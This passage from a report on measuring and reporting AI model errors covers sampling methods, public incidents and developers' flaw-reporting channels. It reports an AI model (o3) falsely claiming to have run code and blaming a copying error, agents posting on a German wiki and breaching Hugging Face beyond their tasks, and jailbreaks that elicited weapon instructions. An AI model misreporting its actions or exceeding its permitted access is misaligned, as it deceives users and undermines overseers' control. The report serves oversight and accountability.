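| Easy | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors in total. The reviewers found 66 different errors between them, so they would conclude that they had missed 8, when they had really missed 34. They agreed so often because both tended to catch the obvious mistakes.

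In general, let *p₁* and *p₂* be the average chances that each reviewer finds an error, and let *c* be the covariance between those chances across errors. The covariance is positive when errors that are easy for one reviewer tend to be easy for the other. The average overlap is *N*(*p₁p₂* + *c*), so the formula returns about *N* × *p₁p₂* / (*p₁p₂* + *c*). In the table, *p₁p₂* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.09, which gives 74% of the true total. An error that neither reviewer could recognise doesn't enter the estimate.

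The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks only statistics and the other only references, their lists will overlap little, even if each misses almost nothing in their own area. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. If 10 of the 40 errors the first reviewer reported turn out not to be errors, and none of those 10 was on the second list, the estimate falls from 100 to 75. Somebody therefore has to decide which reports are right, and which describe the same error, before doing the calculation.

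The formula needs reviewers who have not seen each other's work. Existing complaints, such as PubPeer comments and letters to journals, don't meet this requirement because those critics read one another. If a PubPeer post prompts a reader to write to the editor, the overlap shows only that the reader saw the post.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

A more direct way to find out what checkers miss is to give them material with errors that someone else already knows about. If they catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. Halving the width of that interval would take around 200 planted errors.

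If the same checkers also find 70 real errors, the total is probably about 70 / 0.70 = 100. Using the two ends of the interval gives a range of 86 to 125 errors.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce a published paper's results and look for coding errors. The papers included some with real errors that the organisers had found earlier and kept to themselves. This let the organisers measure what the teams missed as well as what they found.

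Some teams worked without AI, others could use ChatGPT freely, and a third group had to let ChatGPT do the work without reading the paper or code themselves. The teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors each, compared with 0.74 for the ChatGPT-assisted teams and 0.23 for the ChatGPT-led teams. The ChatGPT-led teams also caught a significantly smaller share of the known errors than either other group. The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results are a poor guide to current models. They are better evidence that a detection rate depends on who is checking, with what tools and for how long, and has to be measured again when any of these change.

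Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, because people who invent mistakes tend to invent clear ones. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues made the test more realistic by using genuine mistakes, but these were mistakes that somebody had already found. People also read more carefully when they know there is something to catch. These effects make the detection rate look too high and the estimated total number of errors too low.

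### Measuring a model's errors

An AI developer could use both methods on its own model. The developer has one advantage over ERROR, because it already has the answers and doesn't have to ask an author for them. But the answers come from users' conversations, so it needs their consent.

For the model that answers a million questions about medicines in a month, the developer draws 1,000 answers at random from the conversations of users who have agreed to let specialists read them. It removes names and other identifying details, and records which version of the model gave each answer. Two pharmacists read every sampled answer and the conversation that led to it, without seeing each other's notes. An answer with several mistakes counts as one wrong answer.

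The developer also mixes in 50 answers with known errors. Some could be correct answers in which staff have changed a dose, and others could contain errors that experts have already confirmed. The pharmacists know that the pile contains planted errors, but not which answers have them. Users never see the altered answers.

Suppose the first pharmacist finds 40 wrong answers among the 1,000 real answers and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. If a further check confirms all 58 distinct errors, the error rate in this sample is at least 5.8%. Capture–recapture gives an estimate of about 100 wrong answers, or 10%. If at least one of the pharmacists caught 35 of the 50 planted errors, the second method gives 58 / 0.70, which is about 83 wrong answers, or 8.3%.

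Those two estimates are well within each other's margins of error. Both methods also undercount the errors that are hardest to spot, so the developer should suspect that the true rate is higher than either estimate, provided that no false alarms remain.

With an error rate of 8% to 10%, the model gave between 83,000 and 100,000 wrong answers that month, so the 200 reports from users covered about one in every 400 to 500. If reports double the next month and a new sample shows the same error rate, users have become better at reporting. The developer could also set a target for the share of errors that users report.

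A random sample is much worse at measuring rare errors. If 1,000 answers contain no example of some dangerous mistake, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 answers a month. Sampling dangerous topics more heavily helps. The developer might take 500 answers about children's doses and 500 about everything else, estimate each error rate separately, and then combine the two, weighting each by how often people ask that kind of question. This gives a much better estimate for children's doses without distorting the overall rate. For the rarest mistakes, the developer will still depend on reports from users.

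Privacy limits which conversations the specialists can read. Removing a name may not be enough if someone has described a rare disease and the town where they live. But if the developer also removes a child's age and weight, a pharmacist can't judge the child's dose. The developer might have to leave out some conversations, and those may well be the complicated ones where errors are most likely.

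Requiring consent also distorts the sample, as it does for ERROR. People with embarrassing or frightening conditions may be the least willing to share their conversations. The developer can compare the topics and lengths of shared conversations with automatic counts for all conversations and adjust for any differences, but it can't adjust for differences those counts don't show. Pharmacists could avoid the privacy problem by writing the questions themselves, but they would then be measuring how the model answers pharmacists, who are likely to ask clearer questions than a worried parent.

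Cost is a less serious obstacle, at least for a large company. If two people each read all 1,050 answers and spend ten minutes on each one, the work takes 350 hours and costs $52,500 at $150 an hour. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce one economics paper, so the same money would pay for about 140 reproductions. Repeating the exercise every three months in 20 fields would cost $4.2 million a year. A leading developer could afford this, but a small one would have to choose a few fields where mistakes do the most harm.

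Having the second pharmacist read only a quarter of the answers would save money, but the expected overlap would drop from 12 errors to three, and an estimate based on three shared errors is almost useless. Using an AI model as the second reader would be cheaper still. But if it learned from the same data as the model it is checking, it may have learned the same false claims about a drug, and it would then mark those answers as correct. Before trusting the AI reader with answers that nobody had checked, the developer could test it on errors that human experts had already confirmed and count how many it missed.

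## What outside experts have found in released AI systems

Most of what the public knows about errors in released models comes from people who were not checking a random sample of outputs. For example, a charity searched for the disease it works on, a judge looked up a case, and a mathematician read a boast about problems listed on his own website. Such discoveries can't show how often a model is wrong, but they do show what evidence outsiders can get and how long developers take to act on it.

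In an early case, in November 2022, Meta took down the online demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days because users kept posting the invented papers and other nonsense it produced. Developers now usually keep a product running while they assess the criticism. They rarely withdraw a whole model, although OpenAI did roll back an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

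### Google's health summaries

Google's AI Overviews are short summaries, written by a language model, that appear above the ordinary search results. The British Liver Trust (2026) recounts that in early 2025 it noticed a worrying summary in searches for the normal range for liver blood tests. The numbers were right only for adult men. The sources were three American pages and one Indian page, and the ranges could differ from British ones by up to a factor of ten. The summary also left out that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a patient might read it and skip a follow-up appointment.

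Other charities reported similar problems. In March 2025, 70 British health organisations discussed the summaries at an online meeting, and in May three of them compiled examples in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. One summary listed high-fat foods among those that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid. Pancreatic Cancer UK says it advises the exact opposite, because many patients need those foods to keep up their weight, and those who lose too much may be unable to have treatment.

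Specialists could recognise these errors immediately, but they had to come across them first. Lyme Disease Action checked a summary about antibiotic resistance only because an email on the subject had made someone there curious. The MS Society says it discovered "by chance" a summary that treated two separate forms of multiple sclerosis as successive stages. It corrected the answer without Google's help by publishing a web page on that exact question, which the summary then reflected. However, a charity can't write a page for every question patients might ask, and the same method would work for someone who wanted to put a false claim into a summary.

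The charities presented their report to Google in July 2025, according to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. They did not publish it at that stage. In early January 2026 the Guardian ran an investigation based partly on the same examples, and Google was still showing the misleading liver summary. Google removed it later that month.

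Google left the error up for about six months after the charities explained it, then removed it within weeks of a newspaper article. The evidence had hardly changed in that time, so publicity probably prompted the removal.

The repair was also narrow. Google stopped showing summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that slightly different wording, such as "lft reference range", still produced one. *AI-generated health summaries removed*, an article from the diabetes charity DRWF, quoted Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, who complained that "it's not tackling the bigger issue of AI Overviews for health". Summaries on cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong" also stayed up.

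Google also disputed many of the complaints, telling The Independent that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by good websites. This is a fair reply to some complaints, such as the one about the liver ranges, which were correct for some readers and caused harm because of what the summary left out. But it doesn't adequately answer the complaint about the pancreatic cancer advice. Google did not say which examples its clinicians meant, so outsiders can't check their reasoning.

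These findings don't show how common the errors are. In a Patient Information Forum survey of its members, 49% said they had seen inaccuracies about their own subject in AI summaries, and nearly one in ten said they had evidence that the summaries had misinformed someone they serve. But a charity could answer yes even if only one summary in a thousand was wrong.

Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, describes an audit in which one in nine claims had no support in the sources that the summary cited. The audit measured whether the sources supported the claims, not whether the claims were true. A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it, and a summary can accurately repeat a mistake from a cited page.

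### Wrong answers about voting

Answers to voting questions are easier to check because election offices publish the correct ones. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

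Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. That interface lets programmers send questions to the model without everything Anthropic adds to its consumer chatbot. This concern is reasonable, since most voters use the chatbot, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results through the ordinary website, which resolves most of the objection. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

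Unlike the charities, the testers counted right answers as well as wrong ones, so they could calculate an error rate. Anthropic disputed the test conditions rather than individual answers. Timing matters more with election information than in most fields, because a correction after election day doesn't help someone who was given the wrong registration deadline by a chatbot.

### Invented cases in court

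When lawyers submit AI-written arguments in court, the opposing lawyers are paid to find faults in those arguments. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early American example, the airline's lawyers could not find several of the decisions their opponents had cited because ChatGPT had made them up. The judge fined the lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a public database of hundreds of court decisions from many countries that deal with false citations and other material invented by AI. Opposing lawyers, judges and their clerks usually find these errors when they look up a citation and discover that the case doesn't exist or doesn't match the filing's description of it. The evidence is unusually good because the filing is on record, both sides can respond, and a judge has written down what happened.

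The record of these court cases is much less useful to a developer. A court has to decide whether a lawyer filed a false citation, and often doesn't need to know which model wrote it, which version that was or what the lawyer typed. Without those details, the developer can't reproduce the error. Courts also punish the lawyer, who had a duty to check, so they can decide a case without a response from the developer. Charlotin's database tracks penalties for lawyers but has no column for a developer's response. Most of these cases therefore provide no developer response time to measure, and it is hard to connect any particular case to a change in a model.

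The database also lacks most of the data needed to calculate an error rate. It leaves out false citations that a lawyer caught before filing, that nobody caught, or that appeared in cases that settled before a judge could comment. A rising count is therefore hard to interpret.

### What o3 claimed to have done

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studied OpenAI's o3 before its release and published its findings on 16 April 2025, the day the model came out. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* describes how o3 often claimed to have done things it could not have done. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a number that was not prime and claimed to have tested it by running code, which it had no tool to do. When the user objected, o3 blamed a copying error.

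Transluce's staff noticed this behaviour in their own conversations with o3, then used AI agents to hold many more and look for the same pattern. This gave them evidence of a flaw, where before they had only a handful of odd answers. They did not need OpenAI's logs, because they had set up the conversations themselves and knew which tools o3 had.

Nearly four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the next model, acknowledged that o3 would sometimes make false claims about its actions. OpenAI had trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding jobs with no network access or questions about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. It then compared the two models:

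| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers on impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers when web tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions it declined to answer (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The first three improvements are large, but those tests closely resemble the training tasks. Other researchers designed AbstentionBench, the test in the last row, and the gain there was only nine percentage points. GPT-5 probably learned to admit failure mainly in the kinds of situation it had practised. All four tests use situations chosen to cause trouble, so the percentages are not rates for everyday use.

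OpenAI may have noticed the same flaw on its own, so the new training can't be credited entirely to Transluce. The change also came in a new model, so anyone who kept using o3 that summer had to watch for the problem themselves.

### A false claim about Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the hundreds of problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős and records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and had made progress on 11 others.

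Bloom replied that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). On his site, "open" only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Within days, Weil deleted the post and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

No other developer response described here was as fast. It was also the easiest to make, because OpenAI only had to delete some posts. The model had done nothing wrong. Finding those papers was useful work, as Bloom said himself, and The Decoder points out that literature searches of this kind are hard when terms vary between papers. (The episode is no guide to what current models can prove, as GPT-5 is more than a year old.)

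Bloom could settle the matter in one message because he wrote the list. Most readers would have had to search for ten obscure solutions before they could object, and Weil's colleagues evidently had not looked for them before repeating his claim.

### Agents on a German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on timed tasks that involved online research. Some of the agents began swapping answers on DseWiki, a website for German programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI had not intended this, so it was a model error, but the evidence was on a website that OpenAI did not run.

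The dates below come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), Business Today (2026) and the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* by Seetharaman and Satter.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 May | An agent makes the first successful post |
| 2 June | The wiki's moderator notices what looks like spam |
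| 16 June | Activity reaches thousands of edits within a week |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network start browsing the site |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| Late August | Two outside researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

The wiki's moderator was the first outsider to notice the posts, and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. The posts would have been hard to miss, since the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but working out what they were took different knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, were searching the web for signs of AI agents doing things they shouldn't. They recognised the inhuman speed of the edits and the kind of technical question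 that developers use to test models.

By then the moderator had deleted many of the pages. Von Arx, Byrd and two colleagues rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. They published the rebuilt pages with their report so readers could examine the posts for themselves.

Tying the posts to OpenAI was harder. About half of the names suggested a link, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have used those names. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The visits from OpenAI's network were stronger evidence, especially as the editing stopped a day later, but the case was still circumstantial until OpenAI confirmed it.

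If OpenAI's staff ended the activity on 22 June, they did so within a day of the first visits recorded from its network. But the company said nothing publicly until 5 September, 76 days after those visits. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the posts. The company said it had treated such behaviour as a research matter rather than a security one, and promised a framework for reporting it. It also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication, much as Reinhart and Rogoff complained about their critics.

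Other people took up the search within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, whose public usage statistics showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the new finds included activity from before and after the period in the original report.

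This was possible because the researchers published their data. If they had released only their conclusions, Wiedermann-Möller would have had no list of names and phrases to search for.

Many of the volunteers' finds lack independent confirmation, though, and most of the new sites have no proven link to any company. The volunteers are also looking for agents that resemble those on the first wiki, so they would miss one that used ordinary names and different phrases. Since they all started from the same data, the overlap between their lists can't show how many sites they have missed.

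### What outsiders cannot see

The wiki agents happened to leave their messages in public. In July 2026, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents had coordinated through one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services, so no volunteer could have found their coordination by searching the web.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, to examine the Hugging Face breach, but it set the terms of the review. The review covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. The reviewers got only a few days in OpenAI's offices. Nolan quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who thinks that such groups have to stay "in the company's good graces" if they want to be invited back. Readers can't tell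 whether these reviewers held anything back.

Ordinary conversations are even harder to study than agents. Menczer (*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, 2026) argues that when AI health advice hurts someone, there is no record of it outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Charities can repeat a search and photograph the result, but they can't see what Google showed a particular patient earlier. The patient may not connect a missed diagnosis with something they read months before, and a doctor who sees the harm may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

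Outside experts can't test an unreleased model unless the developer invites them to, as OpenAI did with Transluce and o3. This matters even for a check on released models, because a developer may test agents on the open web for weeks before releasing the underlying model to the public. Those agents can harm the owner of a small wiki, who couldn't test the model even if they knew it existed.

Better access would therefore reveal kinds of errors missing from the cases above. Those cases come from places where outsiders could see the output: public search results, court filings, social media posts and an open wiki. They are not a fair sample of what goes wrong with AI models, just as duplicated photographs are not a fair sample of what goes wrong in science.

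### When the expert is wrong

Experts also report errors in answers that are correct, and this problem grows as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on research calculations in theoretical physics that specialists had already solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several wrong, but when the researchers took these cases back to the specialists, the specialists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle mistakes. Once the specialists corrected them, Astra's answers were right in every disputed case, and it had failed only one problem in the whole test when working under realistic conditions.

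*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. It audited 98 physics questions that a model had been marked wrong on in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that specialists wrote to be extremely hard. The audit attributed 86 of these results to errors in the test, four to the grader, and eight to the model. Leaving out the faulty questions raised one OpenAI model's average score from 47% to 79%. In a second test, on the physics of solids and liquids, 30 of 50 expert-written questions contained errors.

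The first of these corrections may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. An audit that starts from rejected answers will miss questions where the official answer is wrong and the model made the same mistake. But it would take a great many such questions to change the conclusion that the test writers made most of the apparent errors.

As models make fewer errors, a larger share of experts' error reports will be mistaken, even if the experts are as careful as before. Suppose an expert catches every wrong answer but also wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones. If a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, the expert will report those 20 and about four right ones, so 17% of the reports will be mistaken. If a later model gets only one of 100 wrong, the same expert will report that one and about five right ones, so more than 80% of the reports will be mistaken.

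People miss real errors too. OpenAI compared an automatic fact-checker with human checkers when it tested GPT-5, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the automatic checker tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is weak evidence about specialists such as pharmacists or judges, because OpenAI was judging its own tool and its report does not describe the checkers as specialists. It is still a good reason not to treat human verdicts as final.

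A developer that receives an expert's complaint should ask for the reasoning behind it. Someone discovered the physicists' mistakes by comparing both solutions and finding where they diverged. If the physicists had given only a final number, Astra's correct answers might still count as errors.

### What people still have to check in a machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can do much of this checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. But even a perfect proof leaves some questions for specialists, as results on lattice cryptography showed in late 2026.

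Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its designers expect these problems to be hard even for quantum computers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

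Lean could confirm that the attack worked as stated, but companies and governments wanted to know whether their data was still safe. By the end of November, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group had published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging secret keys and signing documents. It expects the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that can resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

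The speed is impressive, though the panel presumably saw the papers before the public did. It also only had to determine whether this attack applies to two published standards whose details every member could look up.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, which means that the number of steps grows roughly like 2 raised to the power (log₂ *n*)ᶜ, where *n* is the size of the problem and *c* is a constant. A specialist has to work out the number of steps for the sizes that people really use, because the growth rate alone doesn't show whether the attack is practical. As an illustration, if *n* is 1,024, then log₂ *n* is 10. If *c* is 2, the attack needs about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take around 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. If *c* is 3, it needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no computer will ever finish. An ordinary polynomial algorithm that takes *n*³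 steps would need 2³⁰, or about a billion. The specialist must also check that the attack applies to the type of lattice in the standard, since it covers only certain structured problems.

Someone also has to read the statement that Lean checked, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file, not that the statement matches the claim in the paper. If an author accidentally defines a kind of lattice so strictly that none exist, any theorem about "all" such lattices is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A cryptographer who reads the definition may spot the problem quickly, without following the proof.

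Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. It would accept a formal proof of an Erdős problem even if someone had solved the problem in 1975, so a formal proof would not have prevented Weil's mistake. Catching that mistake still required Bloom or a thorough search of the literature. Neither a proof checker nor a quick review can settle the panel's view that the lattice attack will improve, because it is a forecast.

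## Where an expert can report a model error

When British charities found errors in Google's health summaries, a membership body, the Patient Information Forum, compiled their examples and presented them to Google. An expert working alone usually has to use whatever reporting channel the developer provides. The large AI developers have well-established channels for reporting security faults, such as a flaw that lets one user read another's files, but an expert who finds an ordinary wrong answer can often do little more than press a thumbs-down button.

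### What each developer accepts

Many reporting policies concern *jailbreaks*, ways to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reviewed how developers handle jailbreak reports. The table uses their account for the weapons bounties and for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The other rows rely mainly on what OpenAI and Google have published.

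| Channel | What it is for | Who can use it | Ordinary wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security reports | Faults that threaten its systems, software or data | Anyone outside the company | No |
| OpenAI, safety bug bounty | Mainly hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company secrets and evasion of account controls | Researchers who apply | Case by case |
| OpenAI, thumbs-down button and content form | Content that may break its terms or the law | Users | Button only |
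| OpenAI and Anthropic, weapons bounties | Jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Researchers they accept | No |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that concern cyberattacks | Anyone | No |
| Google, AI reward programme | Security faults and abuse, such as theft of a user's data | Outside researchers | No |
| Google, Gemini feedback | Inaccurate or unsafe answers | Signed-in users | Yes |
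| Meta, security programme | Conventional security faults | Outside researchers | No |
| SpaceXAI, bug bounty | Conventional security faults | Outside researchers | No, but it gives an email address for "model issues" |

OpenAI is unusually explicit about wrong answers. It can assign CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known security vulnerabilities, to faults in its own products. Its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes anything to do with a model's behaviour or content, such as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

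That rule is reasonable for a list of software faults. But a CVE number lets everyone who finds the same fault use the same name for it, and lets users check whether the company has fixed it. Wrong answers have no equivalent list. Adding hallucinations to the policy would not help much, because OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to faults on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs.

OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bug bounty in March 2026 for problems that are not conventional security faults. Most of the programme covers agents. For example, a researcher can report that text planted by an attacker hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. OpenAI may also consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A chatbot that gives children the wrong dose of a medicine clearly meets the harm condition, but the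 remediation condition is harder to meet because an outside pharmacist does not know what change to the model would fix the problem.

The pharmacist could instead use the thumbs-down button or the content form. On its help page, OpenAI presents both as ways to report content that may break its terms of use or the law, and a wrong dose usually breaks neither. OpenAI also says there that a "Model Quality team" may filter out unreliable websites that users report, which could help if ChatGPT took the dose from a bad source. OpenAI aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but it doesn't promise on its help page to reply to people who report content.

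Google is more welcoming to complaints about accuracy. In *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, it invites users to press a button under any inaccurate answer and add a comment. Google attaches the conversation automatically, and trained staff review the feedback. Google doesn't promise a reply, and it disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This helps privacy but presumably makes it hard to ask the expert a question later. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can only press the button, not add a comment. A professor or hospital doctor may therefore have to switch to a personal account to explain what is wrong with an answer.

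### Google's case for the feedback button

Google's AI reward programme excludes what the company calls content issues, including hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format" for these issues because its main purpose is to attract reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse.

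Two Google vice-presidents, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), give a more practical reason in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They argue that the feedback button records details such as the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to work out why the model behaved as it did and to improve its training over the long term.

This is a good argument for collecting the conversation automatically, because a pharmacist often can't see which version of a model gave an answer and may not realise that something earlier in the conversation affected it. But it doesn't explain why the pharmacist should get no reply. The button also attaches each complaint to a single conversation, so Google can't tell from it how often the model makes the same mistake, unless the expert has tested this and writes it in the comment.

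A developer can combine the button with a proper report. When researchers asked AI developers in mid-2025 what they wanted from a reporting form, several asked for an automatically generated link to the conversation. An expert could send that link with an explanation and test results, and the developer could look up any other details.

Google has experience handling reports from outsiders. According to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, Google paid over 700 researchers more than $17 million in 2025 for reporting vulnerabilities across all its products.

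Independent evaluators also treat security faults and wrong answers differently. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the term "security vulnerability" for a reproducible problem that malicious people could exploit, that almost everyone agrees is undesirable, and that has a specific and feasible technical fix. Transluce calls most of the problems it finds in models "behavioral flaws" instead. A wrong dose in a model's answer can cause harm without an attacker and may have no simple fix, so it would be hard to handle through a process built for security patches. This is a reason to build a separate process for wrong answers, with its own staff and reply deadlines.

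### What happens to the reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe using these channels. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's address for model issues about a serious jailbreak. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one of them with redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. When the two tried Google's feedback buttons, they got no acknowledgement and no way to track their complaint.

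Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper often had to contact someone they knew personally to get a finding to the right team. Most pharmacists and lawyers don't know anyone on those teams.

This is the experience of two people who were reporting jailbreaks and who want developers to change their policies. Someone at SpaceXAI may have read the email and fixed the problem without telling them. But if a report about a chemical weapon got only an automatic reply, an expert who reports a wrong drug dose to the same inbox should not expect a conversation.

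Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers stay silent partly because of legal risk. Acknowledging a report creates a record that the developer knew about a danger, and someone who is later harmed could use that record to argue negligence. They offer no evidence that this explains any particular case. If they are right, the problem may be worse for wrong doses than for jailbreaks, because an injured patient would be an obvious plaintiff.

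A developer can open a better channel quickly, as Anthropic did with its cyber programme. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over worries that it could help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, and can tell other affected companies about the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is so much more open here than in its weapons bounty. Outside pressure also seems to have prompted Google to remove its liver summary.

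### A standard flaw report

Shayne Longpre told Stanford HAI that people who find flaws currently either send the developer an email that is "never to be seen again" or shame the company on social media. In 2025, he, Ruth Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a flaw report that identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. The report also names any policy the flaw violates and carries tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's output, they recommend adding a measure of how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. Conventional bug reports rarely need this, because most software bugs recur whenever someone repeats the same steps.

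Longpre and Appel also want developers to let people report anonymously and still answer questions while the company investigates, which an ordinary email address makes difficult. They propose a central body that would pass each report to every affected company, since a flaw in one model often turns up in others.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre then worked with another group of researchers to turn the proposal into a website called FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI). They first compared 12 existing reporting systems (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). Four belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each took reports only about that company's products. Other organisations ran the remaining eight.

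The 12 reporting systems had little in common. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but there was little sign that developers told competitors about flaws that might affect them too.

Most of the forms also lacked fields for details that developers said they needed. They had a field only for the model's name, or a blank box for everything else. To investigate a flaw, a developer needs to know the version, the product and sometimes which country's laws apply. Claude, for example, may behave differently on Anthropic's website, through its API and inside another company's product.

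The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers wanted long forms so that they could act on reports quickly. Security researchers warned that a long form would discourage people from reporting, and asked for an "unknown" option where a question needs specialist knowledge. Academics pointed out that an outsider usually can't know whether a flaw comes from the training data or from the developer's hidden instructions. They also wanted separate ratings for the harm to one person and the harm to society, because a mistake that looks trivial in one conversation can be serious if millions of people receive it.

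FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the site does not accept the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next. For a wrong dose that nobody has acted on, both answers are no, so FLARE-AI would treat it as a hazard and skip the questions about attackers. If a child had already received the dose, it would be an incident.

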